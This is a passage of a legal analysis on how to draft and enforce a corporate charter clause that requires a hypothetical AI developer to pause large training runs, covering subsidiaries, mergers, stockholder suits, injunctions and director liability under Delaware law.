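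If Example AI copied the halt into its new founding document, the new state's law would decide whether it was valid. Nevada's corporation statute, like section 141(a), makes the board's control subject to limits in the company's articles, so the halt would have a clear basis there. The halt's validity is less certain in Texas. The state's business code makes management subject to a company's governing documents in general terms, but it requires every shareholder to approve a shareholder agreement that restricts the board, and such an agreement lapses once the company lists its shares on a national exchange. An opponent could argue that a halt adopted by majority vote must meet the same conditions. Courts in either state could also decline to follow the Moelis appeal decision, which interprets only Delaware law.

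### Wording for mergers and moves

The founders should first add "whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" after "amend or repeal" in section 11.1. Drafters vary this phrase, and the variations matter. A charter quoted in an opinion on the Delaware Courts website has "whether by merger, recapitalization or otherwise", which would leave a court to decide whether "otherwise" included a conversion. The founders also need a separate rule for transactions that leave the articles in place but make them useless:

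> 11.3 Without the votes in section 11.1, the Corporation shall not merge, consolidate, convert or move to another jurisdiction, including by a merger under section 251(g) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, unless immediately afterwards (a) Articles 9 to 11 bind the surviving or resulting company and every company that controls it, and (b) the Class S share remains outstanding or has become a share with the same rights.

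The express reference to section 251(g) prevents the board from creating a holding company on its own unless both companies keep the halt. The words "every company that controls it" cover the structure that Time used. Without them, a buyer could leave the halt in place at Example AI, own the company as a subsidiary and train the next model in its own name.

The reference to controlling companies would in practice give the trust a veto over most sales of the business, because a large technology company is very unlikely to put Example AI's halt in its own charter. Investors who hope to sell will object, and the founders may prefer to drop the reference and accept the gap. The veto should be lawful. The warning in Jones Apparel concerned limits on the board's role in a merger, whereas section 11.3 requires a stockholder vote. In Avatex, the Supreme Court treated a class vote on any merger as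 an ordinary drafting choice.

### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and buyers

A subsidiary is a separate company with its own charter and directors, so a halt that binds "the Corporation" binds only the parent. Many companies operate entirely through subsidiaries. Laster explains that Goosehead Insurance, the listed company in the Dollens case, was a holding company whose only material asset was a controlling interest in another entity. A training halt that bound only Goosehead Insurance would not have covered any of the business.

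A company can sometimes move its assets without a stockholder vote. Delaware's section 271 (*Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*) requires a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's property. Section 271(c) removes that requirement for transfers to a subsidiary that the company wholly owns and controls, unless the charter provides otherwise.

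A joint venture with another company falls outside that exception, because Example AI would not wholly own it. But the transfer needs a vote only if it covers substantially all of Example AI's assets, and one of several computing clusters probably would not. If Example AI licensed a copy of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it would keep the original and could argue that it had sold nothing. Even if section 271 required a vote, the founders could approve the sale with their own shares, because the section gives the trust no separate say.

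The company could also lose its chips to a lender. Under section 272, it can pledge them as security for a loan without a stockholder vote unless the charter requires one, and a lender that enforces the pledge can also sell them without a vote. A charter term adopted since August 2023 that requires stockholder consent to asset sales covers a lender's sale only if it expressly includes one. The founders could draft the term to include lenders' sales, but lenders might then charge more or refuse to lend.

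The founders can extend the halt to subsidiaries by forbidding the parent to let them train or by putting a matching halt in each subsidiary's charter. Goosehead's agreement used the first kind of wording. The company "shall not permit" listed events without its original owners' approval, and some of those events, such as issuing new shares, covered its subsidiaries. This approach reaches every subsidiary the parent controls, including any it creates later, whether they are Delaware corporations, partnerships or foreign companies. However, a subsidiary that trains breaks no rule of its own, and the parent's duty ends when it sells control of the subsidiary.

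A matching halt in the subsidiary's charter limits the subsidiary's own directors and can survive a sale. But a parent that owns all of the subsidiary's stock can remove the halt at any time. To prevent this, the trust could hold a share with a veto in each subsidiary. The subsidiary would then no longer be wholly owned, so the exception in section 271(c) would not apply. This is a lot of administration for a small trust, and it would be simpler to restrict how the parent votes its shares.

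### Example AI moves a run to a subsidiary

Suppose Example AI has completed a third of a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations when the trigger occurs. It saves the model and stops within 48 hours. The board then creates a wholly owned subsidiary, Example Training, Inc., and transfers the saved model, the chips and 200 engineers to it. Example Training resumes the run the next morning.

Under Articles 9 and 10 as they stand, this probably works. Section 271(c) means that no stockholder votes on the transfer, and Example AI has not itself resumed anything. The trust could reply that section 9.1 requires Example AI to "stop every Large Run", without limiting this to its own runs, and that Example AI can stop its subsidiary's run with a phone call. But read literally, those words would also require the company to stop its competitors' runs, so a court would have to supply some limit, and it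 might well choose runs that Example AI carries out itself. The founders can settle the question with three additions to Article 9:

> 9.5 The Corporation shall not permit any entity it controls to do anything this Article or Article 10 forbids the Corporation to do. The Corporation shall cause every such entity to stop its Large Runs within the 48 hours in section 9.1.
>
> 9.6 The Corporation shall not permit an entity it controls to start a Large Run unless that entity's charter or equivalent document contains the same halt and a two-thirds rule for changing it. The Corporation shall not vote to weaken or remove that halt without the written consent of the holder of the Class S share.
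>
> 9.7 The Corporation shall not transfer or license model weights, or supply computing equipment, to anyone who intends to use them in a Large Run unless the recipient first signs a contract, enforceable by the holder of the Class S share, to observe the same halt. This section applies whether the Corporation acts directly or by selling an entity that holds the weights or equipment.

Section 11.1 already protects Article 9, so these additions need no new rule against repeal.

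Under the new wording, Example AI breaks its charter as soon as it lets Example Training resume the run. If Example Training's own charter also contains the halt, its directors lack the power to resume the run.

The board might then sell 60% of Example Training to a friendly investment fund and claim that Example AI no longer controls it. The fund could not remove the subsidiary's halt alone, because it would have less than two-thirds of the votes, and section 9.6 would stop Example AI from using its 40% to help. If the fund bought 70% instead, it could repeal the halt under corporate law. The trust would then depend on the contract that section 9.7 requires the fund to sign before the sale.

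Section 9.7 also covers buyers with no other connection to Example AI. Suppose the company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and a customer plans to add another 2 × 10^25. Section 9.2 counts all training that contributes to the same model, so the combined training would total 1.1 × 10^26 operations and qualify as a Large Run. Example AI could sell the weights only if the customer accepted the halt. But Example AI might not know what a customer intends, and if it published the weights, it could not get a contract from every user.

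None of this wording binds the founders personally. They could resign, raise money and hire the same engineers at a new company whose charter has no halt. They would have to start without Example AI's weights or chips unless the new company signed the contract in section 9.7.

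## Enforcing the halt in court

Suppose Example AI's charter contains Articles 9 to 11, and the trigger occurs on 1 March 2027. Article 9 bars any Large Run for 90 days, until 30 May. On 10 March the company's lawyer warns the five directors in writing that a new run would breach the charter. They vote for it anyway, and it starts the next morning. The run will cost $400 million, or $5 million a day for 80 days, and will finish on 29 May, just before the halt expires.

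The Secretary of State does not check whether a company obeys its charter. To stop a training run that violates the halt, someone with the right to sue has to learn about the run and file in the Court of Chancery before the run ends.

### Finding out about the run

Section 220 of the DGCL lets a stockholder inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Courts used to read this right fairly broadly. In 2019, for example, the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Palantir to turn over emails to a stockholder because it had done some of its business by email without formal board documents.

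In March 2025 the legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records by listing what counts as "books and records". The list includes the charter and bylaws, recent communications to stockholders, annual financial statements, board minutes and the papers directors received for their decisions. It also includes contracts made under section 122(18), so Example AI's other stockholders could ask to see a halt agreement the company had not disclosed.

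The safety trust holds the Class S share, so it could use section 220 to request the minutes of the 10 March meeting and the directors' papers, although the company would probably claim legal privilege over the lawyer's warning. Training logs, electricity bills and engineers' emails are not on section 220's list of records. A court can order the company to produce other specific records only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. If the chief executive had started the run without telling the board, the run might not appear in the listed records.

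Inspection is also slow. If the trust hears a rumour and sends its demand on 15 March, the company has five business days to respond. By the end of 22 March, the company has spent $60 million on the run. If the company refuses the demand, the trust must sue separately to see the records, which can take months. Section 220 is therefore more useful for collecting evidence against the directors later than for stopping the run.

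The trust is more likely to hear about the run from an employee. Section 9.4(d) does little for that employee, because it covers contracts that would silence the company and does not mention the confidentiality agreements that staff sign. The founders can fill both gaps with a right to information:

> 10.4 The Corporation shall tell the holder of the Class S share within 24 hours whenever [TECHNICAL TRIGGER] occurs and whenever the Corporation or an entity it controls starts a Large Run. It shall give the holder, on request and in confidence, the records needed to check compliance with Article 9. It shall not penalise anyone for reporting a suspected breach to the holder.

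A company willing to defy Article 9 may also ignore this section. But its silence would be a second breach, and an easier one to prove, because the trust would not need to show how many operations the training run involved.

### Who can sue

Section 124 of the DGCL governs lawsuits claiming that a corporation acted beyond its powers. It allows stockholders, the corporation and the Attorney General of Delaware to sue.

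| Who sues | What they can ask for | Main difficulty at Example AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any stockholder | An order stopping the run | Learning about it in time |
| The safety trust | The same order, and enforcement of its veto | Paying for the lawsuit |
| The corporation | Money from the directors or officers responsible | The same directors control the corporation |
| The Attorney General | An order stopping the run, or dissolution of the company | Nobody can make the Attorney General sue |

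A stockholder with even one share can sue the company directly to stop the run. If Example AI's shares trade publicly, an outsider could buy one and arguably sue over a run already under way. Section 327 requires a stockholder to have owned shares at the time of the wrong, but it applies to derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf.

Claims for money are usually derivative, because the company suffers the loss and receives any payment. The stockholder must normally ask the board to sue first, unless at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. At Example AI, that means three of the five directors. Since all five voted for the run after a written warning, a court would probably excuse the stockholder from asking.

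The trust may not be able to afford a major lawsuit, but lawyers sometimes bring these cases hoping the court will award them a fee. The lawyers who sued Goosehead Insurance asked for no damages, and Laster awarded them $950,000 for 557 hours of work by lawyers and professional staff. A fee normally depends on some benefit to the company or its stockholders. Example AI would argue that stopping a profitable run benefits neither. The trust's lawyers would answer that holding a board to its charter is a benefit in itself, but they would have to take the case without being sure that argument would succeed.

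Employees cannot enforce Article 9 as employees, because a charter gives rights to the company's stockholders, not its staff. But many people at AI developers own shares, and an engineer who owns even one can sue as a stockholder. Unexercised options alone do not give an engineer that right.

Members of the public have no claim under the charter either, even though the founders wrote the halt largely to protect them. Someone the model later injured might sue for that injury, but could not use Article 9 to stop the training beforehand. The public has to rely on the trust, a sympathetic stockholder or the Attorney General to enforce the halt.

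### Section 124 and the compute supplier

Lawyers call an act beyond a corporation's powers *ultra vires*. Companies and their trading partners once used this doctrine to escape contracts they regretted. Under section 124, reproduced in Justia's *§ 124. Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* (2012), an act or a transfer of property is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it, but a stockholder can still rely on the lack of power when asking a court to stop the act.

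Suppose $250 million of the $400 million goes to a cloud company that rents chips to Example AI. The charter's ban on the run does not by itself invalidate the rental contract. Example AI cannot use the halt to avoid paying, and the cloud company cannot use it to withdraw and rent the chips to a higher bidder.

If a stockholder sues, the court can set the contract aside only if everyone who signed it is a party to the lawsuit and the court considers the order fair. The court may then award the cloud company compensation for its losses, but not for "anticipated profits", according to FindLaw's *§ 124. Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*. If the cloud company had spent $30 million preparing the chips and expected a $50 million profit, it could recover at most the $30 million. Suppliers therefore have a reason to read Example AI's charter before signing.

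The trust would usually do better to leave the rental contract alone and ask only for an order against the Large Run. The trust would then not have to bring the cloud company into the case, and Example AI could use the chips for smaller runs or for serving customers. Example AI would still owe the rent, which is one reason its directors may resist the order.

Stockholders can lose the protection of section 124 by seeking the wrong remedy. In SEPTA v. Volgenau (2012), a stockholder challenged a merger that had already closed. According to Widener Law's commentary, the Court of Chancery held that section 124 barred the claim to invalidate the merger because the stockholder had not sought to enjoin it. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute* adds that the section does not limit suits for breach of fiduciary duty, so the directors could still face such suits.

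The Volgenau ruling surprised Widener's commentator, who had understood section 124 to cover only acts beyond the powers the state gives a corporation. On that view, the section might not apply to a training run that breaches only the company's own charter. But section 9.3 describes the halt as a limit on "the powers of the Corporation", so a court that followed Volgenau would very likely apply section 124. This would do the founders little harm as long as somebody sues early, because section 124 expressly allows the injunction they would want.

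### Whether the forbidden run is void

It is unclear whether the run would be void or voidable. In the Moelis appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court said that acts a charter specifically prohibits are void. But under the court's test the run might be only voidable, because Example AI could lawfully have repealed Article 9 first.

Laster's opinion in the Goosehead case supports Example AI. He discusses Triplex (1930), in which a shoe company had issued common stock even though its charter omitted the number of shares, which the law then required it to state. The Delaware Supreme Court held the stock void and refused to let a later charter amendment validate it. Laster thinks the stock would now be only voidable, because the company could have stated the number in its charter from the start. Example AI would argue that its charter could likewise have included an exception for this training run.

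The company could also cite the Supreme Court's explanation of its test. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* reports that the court said it asks whether the arrangements in a contract "are themselves contrary to public policy", not whether the parties used the wrong method. Delaware has no public policy against training large models, and the run is unlawful only because this company's charter forbids it.

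The trust's best reply is that every Delaware charter can be amended. If a possible amendment always made a breach voidable, no act would ever be void because the charter prohibited it, yet the Supreme Court listed such acts as void. Triplex is also a little different, because the shoe company's charter left out something the law required, whereas Example AI's charter contains an express ban. The court described the void acts as ones "for which no implicit authority may be rationally surmised", and it is hard to find implicit authority for a run that Article 9 expressly forbids.

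Whether a prohibited training run is void or only voidable may depend on which part of the halt the company breaks. If it resumed training after the 90 days without the trust's consent, the breach would resemble the meeting in Nevins v. Bryan that went ahead without proper notice. The company could have resumed lawfully by getting that consent first, so the run would probably be voidable. During the 90 days, nobody has the power to consent, and the company can train lawfully only if the charter is changed. The trust therefore has a much stronger argument that a run in that period is void.

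The founders might try to settle the matter by adding that any forbidden run "shall be void". In CompoSecure (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court considered similar words in a limited liability company's operating agreement. The claimant conceded that the words, if they applied, would make an unapproved contract incurably void. But according to Laster, the legislature has since abolished that kind of incurable voidness, so the extra words would probably add little.

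If the run is voidable, Example AI can argue that the trust knew about it and accepted it, or that the stockholders later ratified it. The founders have 52.6% of the votes and might claim that their approval was enough. That argument should fail, because otherwise a simple majority could excuse every breach of an article that can be repealed only with two-thirds of the votes and the trust's consent. In Nguyen v. View (2017), the Court of Chancery refused to let a company use the DGCL's ratification procedure for an act that its majority stockholder had deliberately declined to approve. The trust could rely on that case if it had already refused consent.

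These defences matter mostly when someone sues late. If the trust goes to court in the first week, it has hardly delayed, nobody has ratified anything, and section 124 allows an injunction whether the run is void or voidable.

### Getting an injunction in time

The trust would first ask for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until the court can hear more evidence. It would need to show that its claim is plausible, that money could not repair the threatened harm, and that refusing the order would do more damage than granting it. It could then ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial and requires the trust to show a reasonable probability of winning.

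The Court of Chancery can act within days when it has to. On 14 May 2018 the directors of CBS, the broadcaster, sued to stop the company's controlling stockholder from interfering with a board meeting three days later. The court heard the request on 16 May and refused it on 17 May. When Twitter sued on 12 July 2022 to make Elon Musk complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled an October trial within a week. The Delaware Supreme Court has also acted quickly, answering the SEC's questions about the CA bylaw 20 days after receiving them.

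The table applies those timetables to Example AI, assuming that the trust sues on the day the run starts.

| Case | What happened, and how long it took | Cost of Example AI's run by then | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS (2018) | Ruling on an emergency order, 3 days | $15 million | 4% |
| CA v. AFSCME (2008) | Answers from the Supreme Court, 20 days | $100 million | 25% |
| Twitter v. Musk (2022) | Scheduled start of a fast trial, 97 days | $400 million | 100% |
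| Moelis (2023–2024) | First opinion in an ordinary case, 11 months | $400 million | 100% |

Even an unusually fast trial would start after the training run had finished, so the trust has to win an emergency order or a preliminary injunction. A quick hearing may still end in a refusal, as it did in the CBS case.

Example AI would say that the trust suffers no harm, because the run will probably make every share more valuable. The trust should answer that it is losing its veto under the charter, and that money could not replace the veto once the training is complete. Delaware courts have often treated the loss of a stockholder's vote as irreparable harm. The trust's position is strongest if the facts are simple. If the company disputes whether the trigger occurred, the judge may hesitate to stop a $400 million project based on written statements from experts who disagree.

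The trust also needs to plan for a bond. The court's rules require a claimant who obtains one of these orders to provide security, usually a bond, in case the order turns out to be a mistake. If idle chips and staff would cost Example AI $5 million a day, the company might demand a $70 million bond for a two-week halt, which a small trust could not provide. In Guzzetta v. Service Corp. of Westover Hills (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a party wrongly stopped by an injunction can recover only up to the amount of the bond, which gives companies a good reason to ask for a large one. The founders could promise in the charter that Example AI will not seek more than a token amount, but the judge would still set the amount.

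Once the court grants an order, the directors and officers who know about it must obey it too. If they let the run continue, the court can hold them in contempt and fine them personally. Many directors who were willing to violate the charter would be much less willing to disobey a court order.

If the run finishes first, the court cannot return the company to the position it was in before. It could order Example AI to delete the model, but that would destroy property worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and nothing in Article 9 calls for it. The article bans starting, continuing and resuming a Large Run, so the company could argue that it may sell a finished model freely. The founders should remove that reward for finishing quickly:

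> 9.8 The Corporation shall not use, release or transfer any model weights produced in breach of this Article or Article 10 unless the holder of the Class S share has consented in writing.

With this addition, a trust that learned of the run in June could still ask for an injunction against releasing the model. It would also make the breach less attractive, because the directors would be risking $400 million on a model they might never be able to sell. The restriction could not undo harm the model had caused during training or prevent a thief from copying the weights.

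### Making the directors pay

Section 124 lets the company, or stockholders suing on its behalf, seek compensation from directors and officers for losses that their unauthorised acts caused. Example AI's charter probably contains the usual section 102(b)(7) clause, but that clause cannot excuse bad faith or a knowing violation of the law, or prevent an injunction.

Defying a charter is not quite the same as breaking a law, so the directors might defend their choice as an honest business decision that they expected to benefit the stockholders. Ryan v. Gifford (2007) suggests that this defense would fail. A stockholder accused the directors of Maxim Integrated Products, a chip maker, of backdating stock options in violation of a plan that the stockholders had approved. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case, holding that deliberately violating the plan and misleading stockholders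 about it would be disloyal and in bad faith. A charter ranks above a stock option plan, and Example AI's directors had been warned in writing. Because the court's reasoning in Ryan rested partly on deception, they might still point out that they had lied to nobody.

The case would be much harder to win if the directors believed that the trigger had not occurred. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care by the company. If a respected testing firm had told the board that the event fell outside the definition, the directors would at worst have made a mistake, and the section 102(b)(7) clause would probably protect them. An ambiguous trigger therefore weakens both the halt and the threat of personal liability for directors.

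Proving bad faith would not necessarily lead to a large payment, because the company has to have lost something.

- If the court stops the run after five days, the company has wasted up to $25 million, which the directors might have to repay.
- If the run finishes and produces a model worth $700 million, the company has gained $300 million, and the directors will say that it has no loss to recover.
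- If the model causes an accident that costs the company $2 billion, the directors could face a claim far beyond what they could pay.

The threat of damages is therefore weakest when the directors expect the run to succeed, which is presumably why they voted for it. A stockholder could still ask the court to take back any bonuses that depended on the run. Any money recovered would go to Example AI, not the trust.

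Example AI could not reimburse the directors for a judgment in a derivative suit, because section 145 of the DGCL allows a company to cover only their expenses in such cases. Insurance might pay, but policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has finally determined that it occurred. The chief executive has slightly less protection than the directors, because a charter has been able to shield officers from some damages claims since 2022, but not from claims that belong to the company.

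### The same breach under a contract

Now suppose the halt is only in a section 122(18) contract between Example AI and the trust, and the directors start the same run on the same day. The run breaches the contract but is within the company's powers, so the other stockholders and the Attorney General cannot use section 124 to stop it. Only the trust can sue on the contract, and it can agree to drop the case.

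The directors are also safer, because they have defied no charter and section 122(18) authorises remedies against the corporation only.

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose the trust's shares in Example AI would have been worth $5,000 if the company had obeyed the halt, but are worth $5,500 because it didn't. The trust has profited from the breach, so a court might award it only a token $1. Damages would not cover the danger to the public, because that danger is not a financial loss to the trust.

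The parties could agree in advance on damages for a breach, but it is hard to set a sum large enough to deter Example AI and small enough for a court to enforce. If the company expects to spend $400 million on a model worth $700 million, it stands to gain $300 million by breaching.

| Agreed damages | Example AI's expected gain from the breach | Likely attitude of a court |
|---|---|---|
| None | About $300 million | Token damages |
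| $15 million | $285 million | Enforceable if it is a fair estimate of the trust's costs |
| $400 million | A loss of $100 million | Probably an unenforceable penalty |

Delaware courts generally enforce an agreed sum for a breach if the harm was hard to estimate when the parties signed and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. They refuse to enforce a penalty, a sum that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it. The trust could ensure that a breach causes it a real loss by promising in the contract to pay for emergency testing after any forbidden run. If it expected the tests to cost $15 million, it could easily defend that figure as compensation. But $15 million is only 5% of what Example AI hopes to gain, so a determined board would treat it as a modest extra charge for training.

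The legislature could have solved this problem but did not. The 2024 act that created section 122(18) also amended section 261, which concerns merger agreements, after a Court of Chancery decision about Musk's purchase of Twitter. According to the Delaware General Assembly's synopsis, the amendment lets merging companies set penalties for a failed deal even where contract law would otherwise forbid them. Section 122(18) has no such rule and refers to the remedies available under the law governing the contract. Example AI would have a fairly strong argument that the legislature knew how to permit penalties and chose not to permit them here.

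The trust should therefore ask for specific performance, a court order to keep the promise. The trust's lack of financial loss helps, because courts grant such orders when damages would be inadequate. The contract can also state that any forbidden run will cause irreparable harm, and Delaware judges often accept such statements. The DGCL requires no stockholder vote to stop a training run, so the lack of a vote could not block the order.

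A court can still refuse the order on grounds of fairness. If Example AI shows that 90 days without training would bankrupt it, a judge might decline to enforce the contract or limit the order to a few weeks. The trust would then have only its claim for damages, worth $1 or perhaps $15 million. Under the charter, a judge could also weigh hardship when deciding whether to grant an injunction, but the company would have to explain why it should be free to do something it had no power to do.

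The trust would enforce the contract in the same court, through the same emergency procedure, unless the parties have agreed to arbitrate. In that case, the trust should make sure the agreement lets it ask a judge for a temporary order, because much of the run could be completed while the parties choose three arbitrators. At $5 million a day, Example AI would complete more than a third of its training in a month.
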